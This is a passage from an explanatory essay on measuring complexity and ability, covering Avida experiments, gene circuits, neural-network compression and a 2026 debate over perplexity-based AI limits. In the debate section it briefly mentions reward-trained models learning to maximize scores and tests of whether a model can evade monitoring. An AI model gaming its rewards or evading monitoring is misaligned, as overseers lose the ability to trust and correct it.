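Only one of the 26 instructions is itself a logical operation. This is NAND, which compares two bits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Programs have to build the other tasks from it. For AND, for example, a program can apply NAND to its two inputs and then apply NAND to the result and itself, which reverses it. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017), in *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, give the smallest number of NAND steps for each task:

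| Task | The output is 1 when | NAND steps |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | the single input is 0 | 1 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 |
| OR-NOT | one input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 |
| AND-NOT | one input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 |
| XOR | exactly one input is 1 | 4 |
| EQU | the inputs are the same | 5 |

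A program that performs the first four tasks has a function count of 4, and one that performs only XOR and EQU has a count of 2. If each task counts for as many points as it has NAND steps, the second program scores 9 and the first scores 6. But these weights are themselves a kind of description length, since each is the smallest number of NAND steps needed for the task. The weighted count should therefore rise with program length partly because of how it is defined.

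The weights also don't reflect overlap between tasks. A program that performs both XOR and EQU can presumably reuse some steps, as McShea's whale uses the same movements to feed and to swim. Fortuna and colleagues added up the weights for each of the 511 possible combinations of tasks and found a correlation of only 0.54 between these totals and the smallest number of NAND steps that programs with each combination executed.

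The two counts diverged in an experiment by Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), reported in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. They added parasites to Avida, which can infect a host only if parasite and host perform at least one task in common. A successful parasite takes 80 per cent of the host's processor time. All the hosts began with NOT, the easiest task. EQU, the hardest task, evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Most hosts still performed only one task at a time, because each extra task would have let in more parasites. The plain function count therefore hardly changed, while the weighted count rose substantially.

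The parasites often performed four or five tasks each, which let them infect several kinds of host, including kinds that had become rare. A host could escape only by finding a task that few parasites performed, usually a harder one. The comparison with parasite-free populations shows that parasites caused the increase in task difficulty.

### Longer genomes and more tasks

Fortuna and colleagues studied programs of exactly 100 instructions, or about 470 bits. They found programs of this length for all 512 possible sets of tasks, from no tasks to all nine. A genome's length therefore doesn't determine how many functions it has. Two programs with the same set of tasks could differ at all 100 positions.

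Most of those instructions may be unnecessary, though. Fortuna and colleagues took programs that performed a single task and deleted random instructions one at a time, keeping only deletions that left the program able to copy itself and perform its task, until no more could be removed. Harder tasks left longer programs, with a correlation of 0.90 across the nine tasks. These trimmed programs are better upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity than the full genomes. But each performs only one task, so the result shows that harder functions need longer programs and is not direct evidence about having more functions. The result also nearly follows from the definition of difficulty, since a task counts as harder if it needs more steps.

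Programs that could perform harder tasks were also rarer. Fortuna and colleagues estimated that, of the programs that could copy themselves, about one in a thousand could also perform the easiest task and about one in 100 billion could perform the hardest. The easiest task therefore requires about 10 bits of functional information beyond what copying requires, and the hardest about 37.

LaBar and Adami let genomes grow, then counted instructions and tasks in the same organisms. They started from a program of only 15 instructions, which could copy itself but had no spare instructions. They evolved 100 populations at each of several sizes, from 10 to 10,000 organisms, for 250,000 generations, and examined the fittest organism in each surviving population.

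Both the smallest and the largest populations evolved long genomes, with median lengths of 35 instructions in populations of 10 and 36 in populations of 10,000. Populations of about 50 had the shortest genomes. The number of tasks followed a similar pattern, with a median of four in populations of 10, one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, and zero at the other sizes. The correlation between genome length and number of tasks was 0.72 across the populations of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

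This is good evidence that the two quantities tend to rise together in Avida, but the relationship is loose. Going by the medians, populations of 10 and of 10,000 evolved genomes of nearly the same length, about 165 to 170 bits, yet the organisms from the small populations performed four times as many tasks.

Genomes had grown longer in different ways in small and large populations. In a population of 10, luck often matters more than fitness, so slightly harmful extra instructions can spread, and later mutations may turn them into something useful. In a population of 10,000, harmful insertions nearly always die out, but so many mutations occur that some rare insertion is helpful from the start. A genome in the large populations could therefore grow because the insertion added a new ability, while in the small populations the extra length tended to come before the ability.

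LaBar and Adami ran three further experiments that help to separate cause from correlation.

- Longer genomes collect more copying errors per generation, which might speed up evolution by itself. When LaBar and Adami held the number of errors per genome constant, the median in populations of 10 fell from four tasks to two. That was still more than at any other population size, so faster mutation explains only part of the difference.
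- They made every inserted instruction a blank one, which could do nothing until it mutated again. Populations of all sizes then evolved longer genomes and more tasks than before.
- They made deletions nine times as common as insertions. The small populations lost their advantage, and only the largest had a median above zero.

Together, these results suggest that extra length helps to cause new functions by providing material for mutations to work on. But it can also do harm. In the original experiment, 47 of the 100 populations of 10 died out because they evolved large genomes, which accumulated harmful mutations until no offspring could reproduce. LaBar and Adami left these populations out of their statistics. Including them as long genomes with no functions would presumably have weakened the correlation.

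### Counting only the information that matters

A long genome may contain many instructions that do nothing. *Physical complexity* tries to leave these out by measuring how much information a genome holds about the environment in which it evolved. Adami and Cerf, in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, define it for a sequence s in an environment e as

K(s : e) = |s| − K(s|e)

Here |s| is the length of the sequence, and K(s|e) is the length of the shortest program that produces s from a complete description of the environment. That program must contain in full the part of s that is unrelated to the environment, so subtracting K(s|e) from |s| leaves the length of the part that reflects the environment.

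Nobody can find K(s|e) by looking at a single genome, because useful and useless instructions look the same. Adami and Cerf's solution is to compare many copies that have adapted to the same environment. If a position matters, natural selection removes most of the variants, so nearly all the copies agree there. If it doesn't matter, mutations accumulate and the copies differ. This gives the estimate

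C ≈ ℓ − Σ Hᵢ

where ℓ is the number of positions and Hᵢ is the entropy at position i, on a scale where 0 means that all copies agree and 1 means that every letter is equally common.

Adami and Cerf use the example of transfer RNA, a small molecule that cells use to build proteins. They compared 32 sequences from one species of bacterium. Some positions pair up and vary together, so Adami and Cerf counted the variation in each pair only once. They also left out the three letters that differ according to which amino acid the molecule carries. Of the remaining 73 letters, they attributed 29 to random variation and 44 to information, which is 88 bits.

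Physical complexity uses natural selection to determine which details are random, a distinction that caused trouble for effective complexity. A frozen accident still counts if changing it would now harm the organism. But the method works only for information that a population inherits, so it can measure the inherited starting point of a mind but not what a person learns later, such as the Finnish they learned as a child.

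Like a function count, and unlike Kolmogorov complexity, physical complexity also changes when an organism moves to a different environment. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, give the example of a bacterium that causes respiratory illness. In a nasal passage, its complexity is a little under a million base pairs. It would die almost anywhere else, so its complexity there is close to zero.

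Adami and colleagues then tracked physical complexity in a population of 3,600 Avida programs with genomes fixed at 100 instructions. They compared the dominant program before one evolutionary leap with the dominant program about 200 generations later. Physical complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions, a gain of roughly 27 bits.

To get these figures, they tested mutants of each program with up to eight changes and measured how many still copied themselves at least as well as the original. The result depends a good deal on which mutants and effects they count. The gain is 3.0 instructions if they leave out mutants that do better than the original, and 6.4 if they include those mutants but ignore interactions between mutations.

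Physical complexity rose over most of the experiment, apart from temporary dips. Just after a leap, nearly all the programs descend from one recent ancestor, so even useless positions are the same in every copy. This makes the complexity estimate too high, and it falls as those positions start to vary.

Adami and colleagues argue that the long-term rise is unavoidable in a large asexual population with a fixed environment and a fixed genome length. Suppose a program depends on 50 of its 100 instructions. If a mutation spoils one of the 50, the program copies itself more slowly and its descendants die out. If a mutation makes one of the unused instructions useful, the new program's descendants take over the population. The number of useful instructions can therefore go up but not down. This argument seems not to cover a mutation that replaces a long routine with a shorter, faster one, as the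 school method of multiplication could replace a multiplication table. The program would then do better while depending on fewer instructions.

Adami and colleagues didn't compare physical complexity with the number of tasks, so their experiment didn't test whether complexity and ability evolve together, though it is sometimes taken to show that they do. They say they assume that an organism's complexity reflects that of its genome. The setup nearly guarantees the increase in information, and the link to functions is an assumption.

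Information can also increase without any new function. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved controllers with only 12 on-off units for simulated animals that had to find their way through a maze. Several measures of how much information the controllers processed and combined rose as the animals improved, although the animals still had only one task. These measures aren't description lengths, but physical complexity could also rise without a new function, since a program can gain instructions that improve what it already does.

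### When every letter matters

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, argue that one can't measure this information by counting the positions in a genome that selection preserves. Selection preserves at least 7 per cent of the human genome, which at two bits per letter comes to about 49 megabytes, enough for the text of some 80 books. Peck and Waxman think such figures can be far too high, because the preserved letters weren't necessarily selected in the first place.

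They illustrate the problem with an extreme version of a standard model of evolution, in which the effect of each letter in the genome depends on all the others. A bacterium starts with a random genome of 5 million letters, and any single change that improves it spreads through the population. Evolution stops after only about 17 improvements, because every possible single change then does harm. A count of protected positions would therefore give a total of 10 million bits, yet only about one letter in 300,000 has changed and the rest of the sequence is still random.

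A rough calculation shows how large the error is. The final genome is fitter than its 15 million neighbours, the genomes that differ from it by one letter. In this model each genome's fitness is independent of its neighbours' fitness, so about one random genome in 15 million would do as well by this test, which corresponds to about 24 bits.

The criticism applies more to the usual way of estimating complexity than to Adami and Cerf's definition of it. If many populations in this model started from different random genomes, they would end with different genomes. Comparing genomes across these populations would show variation at nearly every position, so the estimated complexity would be close to zero. The mistake comes from looking at a single population, whose genomes match because they share an ancestor. Biologists can't easily avoid this mistake because they usually have only one evolutionary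 history to study.

The programs in Avida probably don't behave like Peck and Waxman's bacterium. In the tests by Adami and colleagues, the share of mutants that did at least as well as the original fell by a factor of five or six with each additional change, from one change to eight, as expected if most mutations acted nearly independently. In Peck and Waxman's extreme case, the share would be zero after one change and tiny but roughly constant after more. Their objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 49 megabytes, but it casts less doubt on the figures from Avida.

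### Circuits of three genes

Genes can switch one another on and off, and small groups of them form circuits that control processes such as a cell's daily rhythm. Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, examined every possible circuit of three genes in a simplified model. Each gene is either on or off, so a circuit has eight possible states. Each gene has a rule that gives its next state for each of these eight, and the rule takes 8 bits to write down. The three rules take 24 bits, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different circuits.

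Payne and Wagner define a circuit's function as settling from a particular starting state into a particular stable state. They also count combinations, so a circuit that can go from each of two starting states to a different stable state has two single functions and one double function.

All the circuits take 24 bits to list in full, but some rules have shorter descriptions because a gene may ignore one or more of its neighbours. Payne and Wagner therefore measured a circuit's complexity by the number of links that affect it. They found essentially no correlation (−0.008) between this number and the number of functions.

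The circuit with the most functions has 255 of them but only three links, one from each gene to itself. Each gene keeps its initial value, so all eight states are stable. Each stable state counts as one function, and so does every combination of them, for a total of 255. The circuit stays in whatever state it starts in and does nothing else, much like the copying program that Choi's formula scored too highly.

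Payne and Wagner got a very different result when they grouped the circuits by their wiring diagrams, which show which genes affect each gene but not how. There are 104 of these diagrams, or *motifs*. Every motif had at least 12 functions, half had about 1,000 or more, and the one with every possible link had 28,990. Across motifs, complexity and the number of functions were strongly correlated, at 0.78.

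The stronger correlation comes largely from the counting method. A motif gets credit for every function that any circuit with that wiring can perform, and motifs with more links include many more circuits (the correlation is 0.90). Similarly, a street with 200 houses will probably have more languages spoken on it than a street with two, even if its residents don't each speak more languages.

The count also includes behaviour that hardly seems like a function. A motif with no links has 64 functions, while a loop in which each gene affects the next has only 12. Without links, each gene goes to its own fixed state wherever it started, so a circuit reaches the same end from all eight starting states. Payne and Wagner count this as eight functions. A count of only useful responses to the environment would leave them out.

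Having several functions restricts how a circuit can be wired, but this doesn't imply that the circuit needs more links. On average, 89 per cent of the motifs could perform a given single function, but only 42 per cent could perform a given pair.

### Cutting links in a network

Zenil, Kiani and colleagues (2017) came closer to comparing Kolmogorov complexity itself with what a network can do. In *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems*, they took all possible five-node networks, removed links and nodes one at a time, and estimated how each removal changed the complexity of the wiring.

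Their estimate comes from breaking the table of connections into small blocks and looking up how often very small random programs print each block. A block counts as simple if these programs print it often. This method works better on short patterns than ordinary compression software such as gzip, but the whole table for five nodes is only 25 bits, so the choice of reference machine could change the estimate a lot.

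Removing a part can make a description longer. "Connect everything" fully describes a network in which every node has a link to every other. If the network loses one link, the description must also specify which one is missing. A mutation can therefore increase Kolmogorov complexity while reducing the number of links, the measure Payne and Wagner used for the complexity of their circuits.

To see what the networks could do, Zenil and colleagues treated each node as a switch that applies a simple logical rule to its inputs. A network of five switches has 32 possible states. Whatever state it starts in, it ends up in a stable state or a repeating cycle, both of which are called *attractors*. When the researchers removed links whose loss made the wiring more complex, the number of attractors tended to rise. The difference was small but statistically significant. The attractors also became shallower,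 meaning that fewer states led to each.

The second effect follows from the first by arithmetic. Each of the 32 states leads to exactly one attractor, so an average of 16 states lead to each attractor when there are two, and eight when there are four. With more attractors, a disturbance can more easily push the network from one to another, so a network that gains attractors necessarily becomes more fragile in this sense.

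Cepelewicz (2018), in *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed*, describes the result as an increase in the number of functions, but attractors are only a stand-in for functions. The attractors of a gene network may correspond to different cell types, each with a function, but a randomly wired network can also have many attractors that serve no function. Zenil and colleagues also applied their method to real cells, including maturing immune cells. These cases can't confirm the link because they inferred the attractors from the network's complexity instead of counting them separately.

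This study provides better evidence about causes than a correlation alone would, because the researchers changed the networks themselves and used random removals as a control. Cutting a link changed the number of attractors. But nobody can change a network's Kolmogorov complexity without changing its wiring, so the experiment can't show that the longer description caused the extra attractors. It does support the claim that an estimate of complexity can help predict which cuts will add attractors.

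### Postures and processors

For real animals, there is very little evidence beyond comparisons of behavioural repertoires with brain size. LaViers (2019), in *Counts of mechanical, external configurations compared to computational, internal configurations*, counted the internal and external states that an animal or robot can be in. The internal states are those of its neurons or transistors, each of which is either on or off. The external states are its postures. If joint i can take Rᵢ distinguishable positions, the number of postures is the product of the Rᵢ over all joints. The base-2 logarithm of this number is the number of bits needed to specify a posture.

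| System | What LaViers counted | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| NAO, a small humanoid robot | postures | 218 |
| Fountains at the Bellagio hotel, Las Vegas | positions of the jets, and which are on | 4,429 |
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm | neurons | 302 |
| The same worm | postures, from 100 angles along its body | 491 |
| The same worm | postures, as mixtures of four basic shapes | 23 |

Neither count is quite what is needed here. The internal count is more like storage space than description length. It measures how many states a system could be in, so an empty memory chip can score as high as a full one. The external count measures postures, not functions. The fountains have about twenty times as many bits as the robot, but few people would say the fountains can do more.

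Even so, the counts show that a machine can become far more complicated inside while changing little outside. LaViers compared 20 robots built between 2000 and 2015. The number of transistors in their processors grew greatly, but the number of postures, expressed in bits, showed no clear trend and never exceeded about 465 bits. A robot may use a better processor to do new things with the same body, and a count of postures would miss this.

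LaViers reports that internal and external counts rise together in animals. The correlation is weak at best, because the external counts for different species come from very different models. For humans alone, LaViers used a public health diagnostic, a motion-capture file and a computer animation of breathing, which gave widely different counts.

The number of bits needed to describe a roundworm's posture depends heavily on the model. A model with 100 separate angles gives the worm more bits of posture than it has neurons, while a model with four basic shapes gives it far fewer. The four shapes account for about 95 per cent of how the worm moved on a laboratory dish, but LaViers keeps both figures because the worm may use other postures elsewhere. When astronauts took pavement ants to the International Space Station, the ants behaved in ways that nobody had seen in their species on Earth.

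## What measurements of trained neural networks show

Researchers can read every parameter of a trained neural network, whereas nobody can read the strength of every synapse in an ant's brain. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with a short program that combines them, they determine everything the network does, so the weights and the program completely describe a developed system. For a network with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 128 billion bits.

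A program that repeats AlphaGo Zero's training is a far shorter description of its weights than the file that stores them. This method doesn't work for a language model, because the program would have to include the text the model learned to predict. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes, over 400 times as much as a 16-gigabyte file of weights.

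Compressing a network is easily confused with using a network to compress something else. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses |H| for the length of the network's own description and |D:H| for the length of data D given the network. Because a network that had memorised a novel could reduce it to a few bits, the minimum description length principle favours the network with the smallest sum of the two lengths.

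### Rounding off the weights

The simplest way to shorten a network's description is to store each weight less precisely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tried this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They cut off extreme weights and rounded the rest to a fixed number of evenly spaced values. With 16 values, for example, each weight takes 4 bits, and the largest model's description shrinks from 110 billion bits to 28 billion.

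Urdshals and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of values that raised the model's *loss* by no more than 0.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the tokens in the text.

Strictly, this gives an upper bound on the complexity of the rounded network, not the original. In the usual units, a rise of 0.5 in the loss means the model assigns the correct next token about 40 per cent less probability than before, so it predicts noticeably worse. Urdshals and colleagues chose 0.5 because the loss began to rise steeply around that point, and they report similar results with other tolerances.

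To explain why some networks tolerate more rounding than others, they use *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. In a network with only two parameters, if both matter, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a small disc with area proportional to ε. Halving ε halves the area, so it takes one more bit to specify a good enough setting. If only one parameter matters, the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so halving ε takes only half a bit more.

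In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and specifying one of them takes about

λ log₂(1/ε) bits

The number λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, so at a tolerance of 1/256 the two descriptions take about 8 bits and 4 bits. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has a λ of d/2, but λ can be much smaller than that in a neural network. Counting parameters can therefore greatly overestimate the network's complexity.

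Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. Urdshals and colleagues estimated it by randomly moving the weights around their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. They compared these estimates with the rounding results for snapshots of each model taken during training. Snapshots with higher estimates needed finer rounding, and the relationship was close to linear (R² = 0.98), although they left some snapshots out of the fit. The estimates depend on the settings of the procedure, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the ranking of networks by complexity than for the number of bits any of them needs.

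### Bits per parameter

Rounding gives only upper bounds, but random data can also give a lower bound, which is very hard to get for any other kind of mind.

Morris and colleagues trained small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so there was no pattern to learn. Each token carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. After training, they calculated how many bits the same data would take to encode using the model. For example, if 30 million bits of random data take only 5 million with the model, the other 25 million must be in the weights.

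The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount they stored levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.8 for 32-bit weights. Doubling the file's length added only 9 per cent to what the models could store, so most of the extra digits that double a network's length in Choi's example would be of little use for memory.

One of these models, with 6.86 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits in a file of about 110 million bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity almost certainly lies between those two figures, unless a short program generated the random numbers. In that case, its complexity would be tiny, like AlphaGo Zero's. But the model would presumably store just as many bits if the numbers came from coin flips, since it is very unlikely to have learned how such a program works.

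Other researchers get lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for models that learned invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers add to a finished model.

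Differences in training probably explain part of this range. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps, while the adapter runs lasted at most 16,000. On the largest dataset, several adapters scored zero for memorisation. The method counts a sequence as memorised only when its length falls below 704 bits, and no sequence did. One of these adapters had still learned to expect random tokens instead of ordinary text, which cut the length of an unseen sequence from 1,068 bits to about 840. The figures in this range are therefore lower bounds on what a network can store, and they depend on how much effort went into training it to store data.

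At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, almost thirty times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. This estimate extrapolates a long way from models with at most 20 million parameters. It also measures how much random data the model could hold, not how much it has learned from text.

### From memorising to generalising

A model that has memorized as many random tokens as it can store can only complete sequences it has seen, while a model trained on real text can also learn rules that apply to new text.

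For a single task with a short rule, memorising the examples takes a longer description than the rule once there are enough of them. By Choi's figures, the school method of multiplication is shorter than a table once the table has 115 products. Urdshals and colleagues make the same argument about networks. Two networks can have the same loss even though one uses a large share of its weights to memorise the training data and the other uses only a few for a general solution. The second should tolerate more rounding of its weights.

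Morris and colleagues looked for the change from memorising to generalising by training models on different amounts of real text. They measured *unintended memorisation*, which is what a model retains about particular training examples rather than about text in general. A model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have memorised the answer or worked it out. To separate these cases, they compared each model with a stronger one trained on much more text, and counted only the bits by which the first model's description of an example was shorter than the stronger model's.

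As the training set grew, unintended memorisation rose and then fell. Predictions of new text got worse as the training data approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every example has to store what the examples have in common.

The experiment doesn't show that the models became simpler as they generalised. Unintended memorisation excludes general knowledge by definition, but general knowledge takes up space in the weights too. The experiment also compared different models trained on different amounts of text, rather than following one model as it changed from memorising to generalising.

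The Pythia measurements do follow individual models through training, and the estimated description length rose. Later snapshots had higher learning coefficients and needed finer rounding. This is compatible with the argument about multiplication. A network's description gets shorter when one rule replaces many stored answers, but a language model also keeps learning new things from its training text, and in Pythia what the models learned evidently added more to the description than such rules removed. So a rise in description length can come from memorising examples or from acquiring new abilities, and one has to test the network to find out which.

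### Prediction as compression

The other quantity, |D:H|, measures how well a network compresses data when the sender and receiver both have a copy of the network. The usual method is *arithmetic coding*. The network gives a probability to each possible next token. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths match these probabilities and picks the segment for the token that comes next. The sender then repeats this within the chosen segment for each following token.

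Suppose that a message has three tokens, to which the network gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The final segment has a length of 1/64, and it takes about 6 bits to name a point inside it. The receiver runs the same network, makes the same divisions and reads off the tokens. The length of a message is therefore

bits ≈ −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂) − log₂ p(x₃) − …

with at most about 2 bits to spare for the whole message. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the loss added up over all the tokens, so a network that predicts better also compresses better.

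One can also turn a compressor into a predictor. If a code uses 3 bits for one word and 10 bits for another, those lengths correspond to probabilities of 1/8 and 1/1,024.

*Perplexity* expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

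None of this includes the length of the network itself, so a low loss shows that a network contains a lot of information about the text, but not how compactly it stores that information.

### A speed limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of successive models on code from the company's codebase. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a newer model that began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the figures for GPT-3.5 and the newer model equal 1.43 and 1.10 bits per token, so the newer model would compress the same code into a file nearly a quarter smaller.

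(The whole improvement, 0.23, is less than half of the 0.5 that Urdshals and colleagues allowed the loss to rise. The two figures come from different text, but the comparison suggests that a network can lose a great deal of ability within that tolerance.)

Pachocki argues partly that tests of particular abilities stop being informative as models improve. GPT-4 had largely mastered the benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and those older models would do very badly on most modern ones. Perplexity should stay informative for longer. Pachocki also thinks that new abilities come mainly from better compression, and proposes that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not go beyond a limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set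 AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

If perplexity tracked ability, one could measure a model's ability without listing any tasks. But Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 without knowing what they will be. So a lower score suggests that a model can do more things, but one can't tell from it which things or how many.

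Equal improvements in the score may not be equally important either. Code is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity near this limit to correspond to larger increases in intelligence.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a reply on December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and gives Anthropic's own figures, but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss measures a model only as it is after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems.

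Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
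| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores were 130, 133 and 140.

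The same pattern appears over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining and from step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki had already conceded that such reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. Written reasoning makes more tasks possible without changing a model's weights, much as a pencil helps a person multiply large numbers.

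Even when training does change the weights, a new ability may add very little to their description. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. Adjusting only 200 numbers taught it a new task with about 90 per cent of the performance of full training. At 32 bits each, those numbers take up 6,400 bits, less than a millionth of the model's file. OpenAI hasn't released o3's weights, so outsiders can't check whether reinforcement learning added as little to their description.

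Kaplan also argues that loss would be easy to game, an instance of Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a company could keep a model's loss on code above the limit by leaving much of the code out of pretraining, then teach the model to program later. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan's suggested alternatives include benchmarks for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

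Companies' losses would be hard to compare even if every company were honest, because they use different test data and different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If one company's tokens are on average a fifth longer than another's, its loss per token will be about a fifth higher even when its predictions are just as good. Measuring loss in bits per character would correct for the difference in tokenisers but not for the difference in test data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that one can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

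Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using pretraining loss to rank finished models. They don't settle Pachocki's narrower claim that better pretraining makes new abilities possible. Loss is also still a sensible way to compare pretrained models on the same data. The capability scores aren't neutral either, because they depend on which benchmarks the index includes.

### What counts as one ability

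One can instead choose the abilities first and test for each of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives a system a score from 0 to 100 per cent, made up of ten abilities that count for 10 per cent each:

- general knowledge
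- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. Addition and multiplication, for example, belong to one ability because people who are good at one are usually good at the other. This criterion is much easier to apply than McShea's, which requires knowing how natural selection acted on a species. But skills that go together in people may not go together in machines; a pocket calculator, for instance, multiplies accurately but can't follow even a simple proof.

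The number ten also doesn't come from the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities, which cover more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch. Storing and retrieving long-term memories is a single ability in the 16-ability version, but the AGI list counts it as two, as later versions of the theory do, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the AGI score.

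Some functions on the list aren't tasks. Speed is how quickly a system performs its other functions, and many of those functions require working memory. A faster computer could raise a system's score without enabling it to do anything new.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but proposes a very different measure. Half of the score is the average of four kinds of reasoning (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal), and the other half is for sensory and motor skills. A system with perfect reasoning but no senses or body would score 0.5. With a camera, a microphone and the ability to interpret their recordings, the same system could in principle score 100 per cent on the AGI list without being able to pick up a cup.

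Adding up the ability scores causes another problem. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on storing long-term memories. The system still gets 9 points out of 100 for speed, although it can't retain anything new between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with full marks for everything except long-term storage would score 90 per cent, but it might be less than nine-tenths as useful as a person to someone who had to explain their job to it again every morning.

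An important advantage of a fixed list is that nobody can drop the areas in which a favoured system does badly without openly revising the definition, because psychologists' theory determines the areas in advance (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). But Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose the weights and adapt human tests to machines, and they don't say whether it is enough for a system to perform a task when prompted. Counting the 80 narrow abilities equally would still give the most weight to the areas psychologists had divided most finely.
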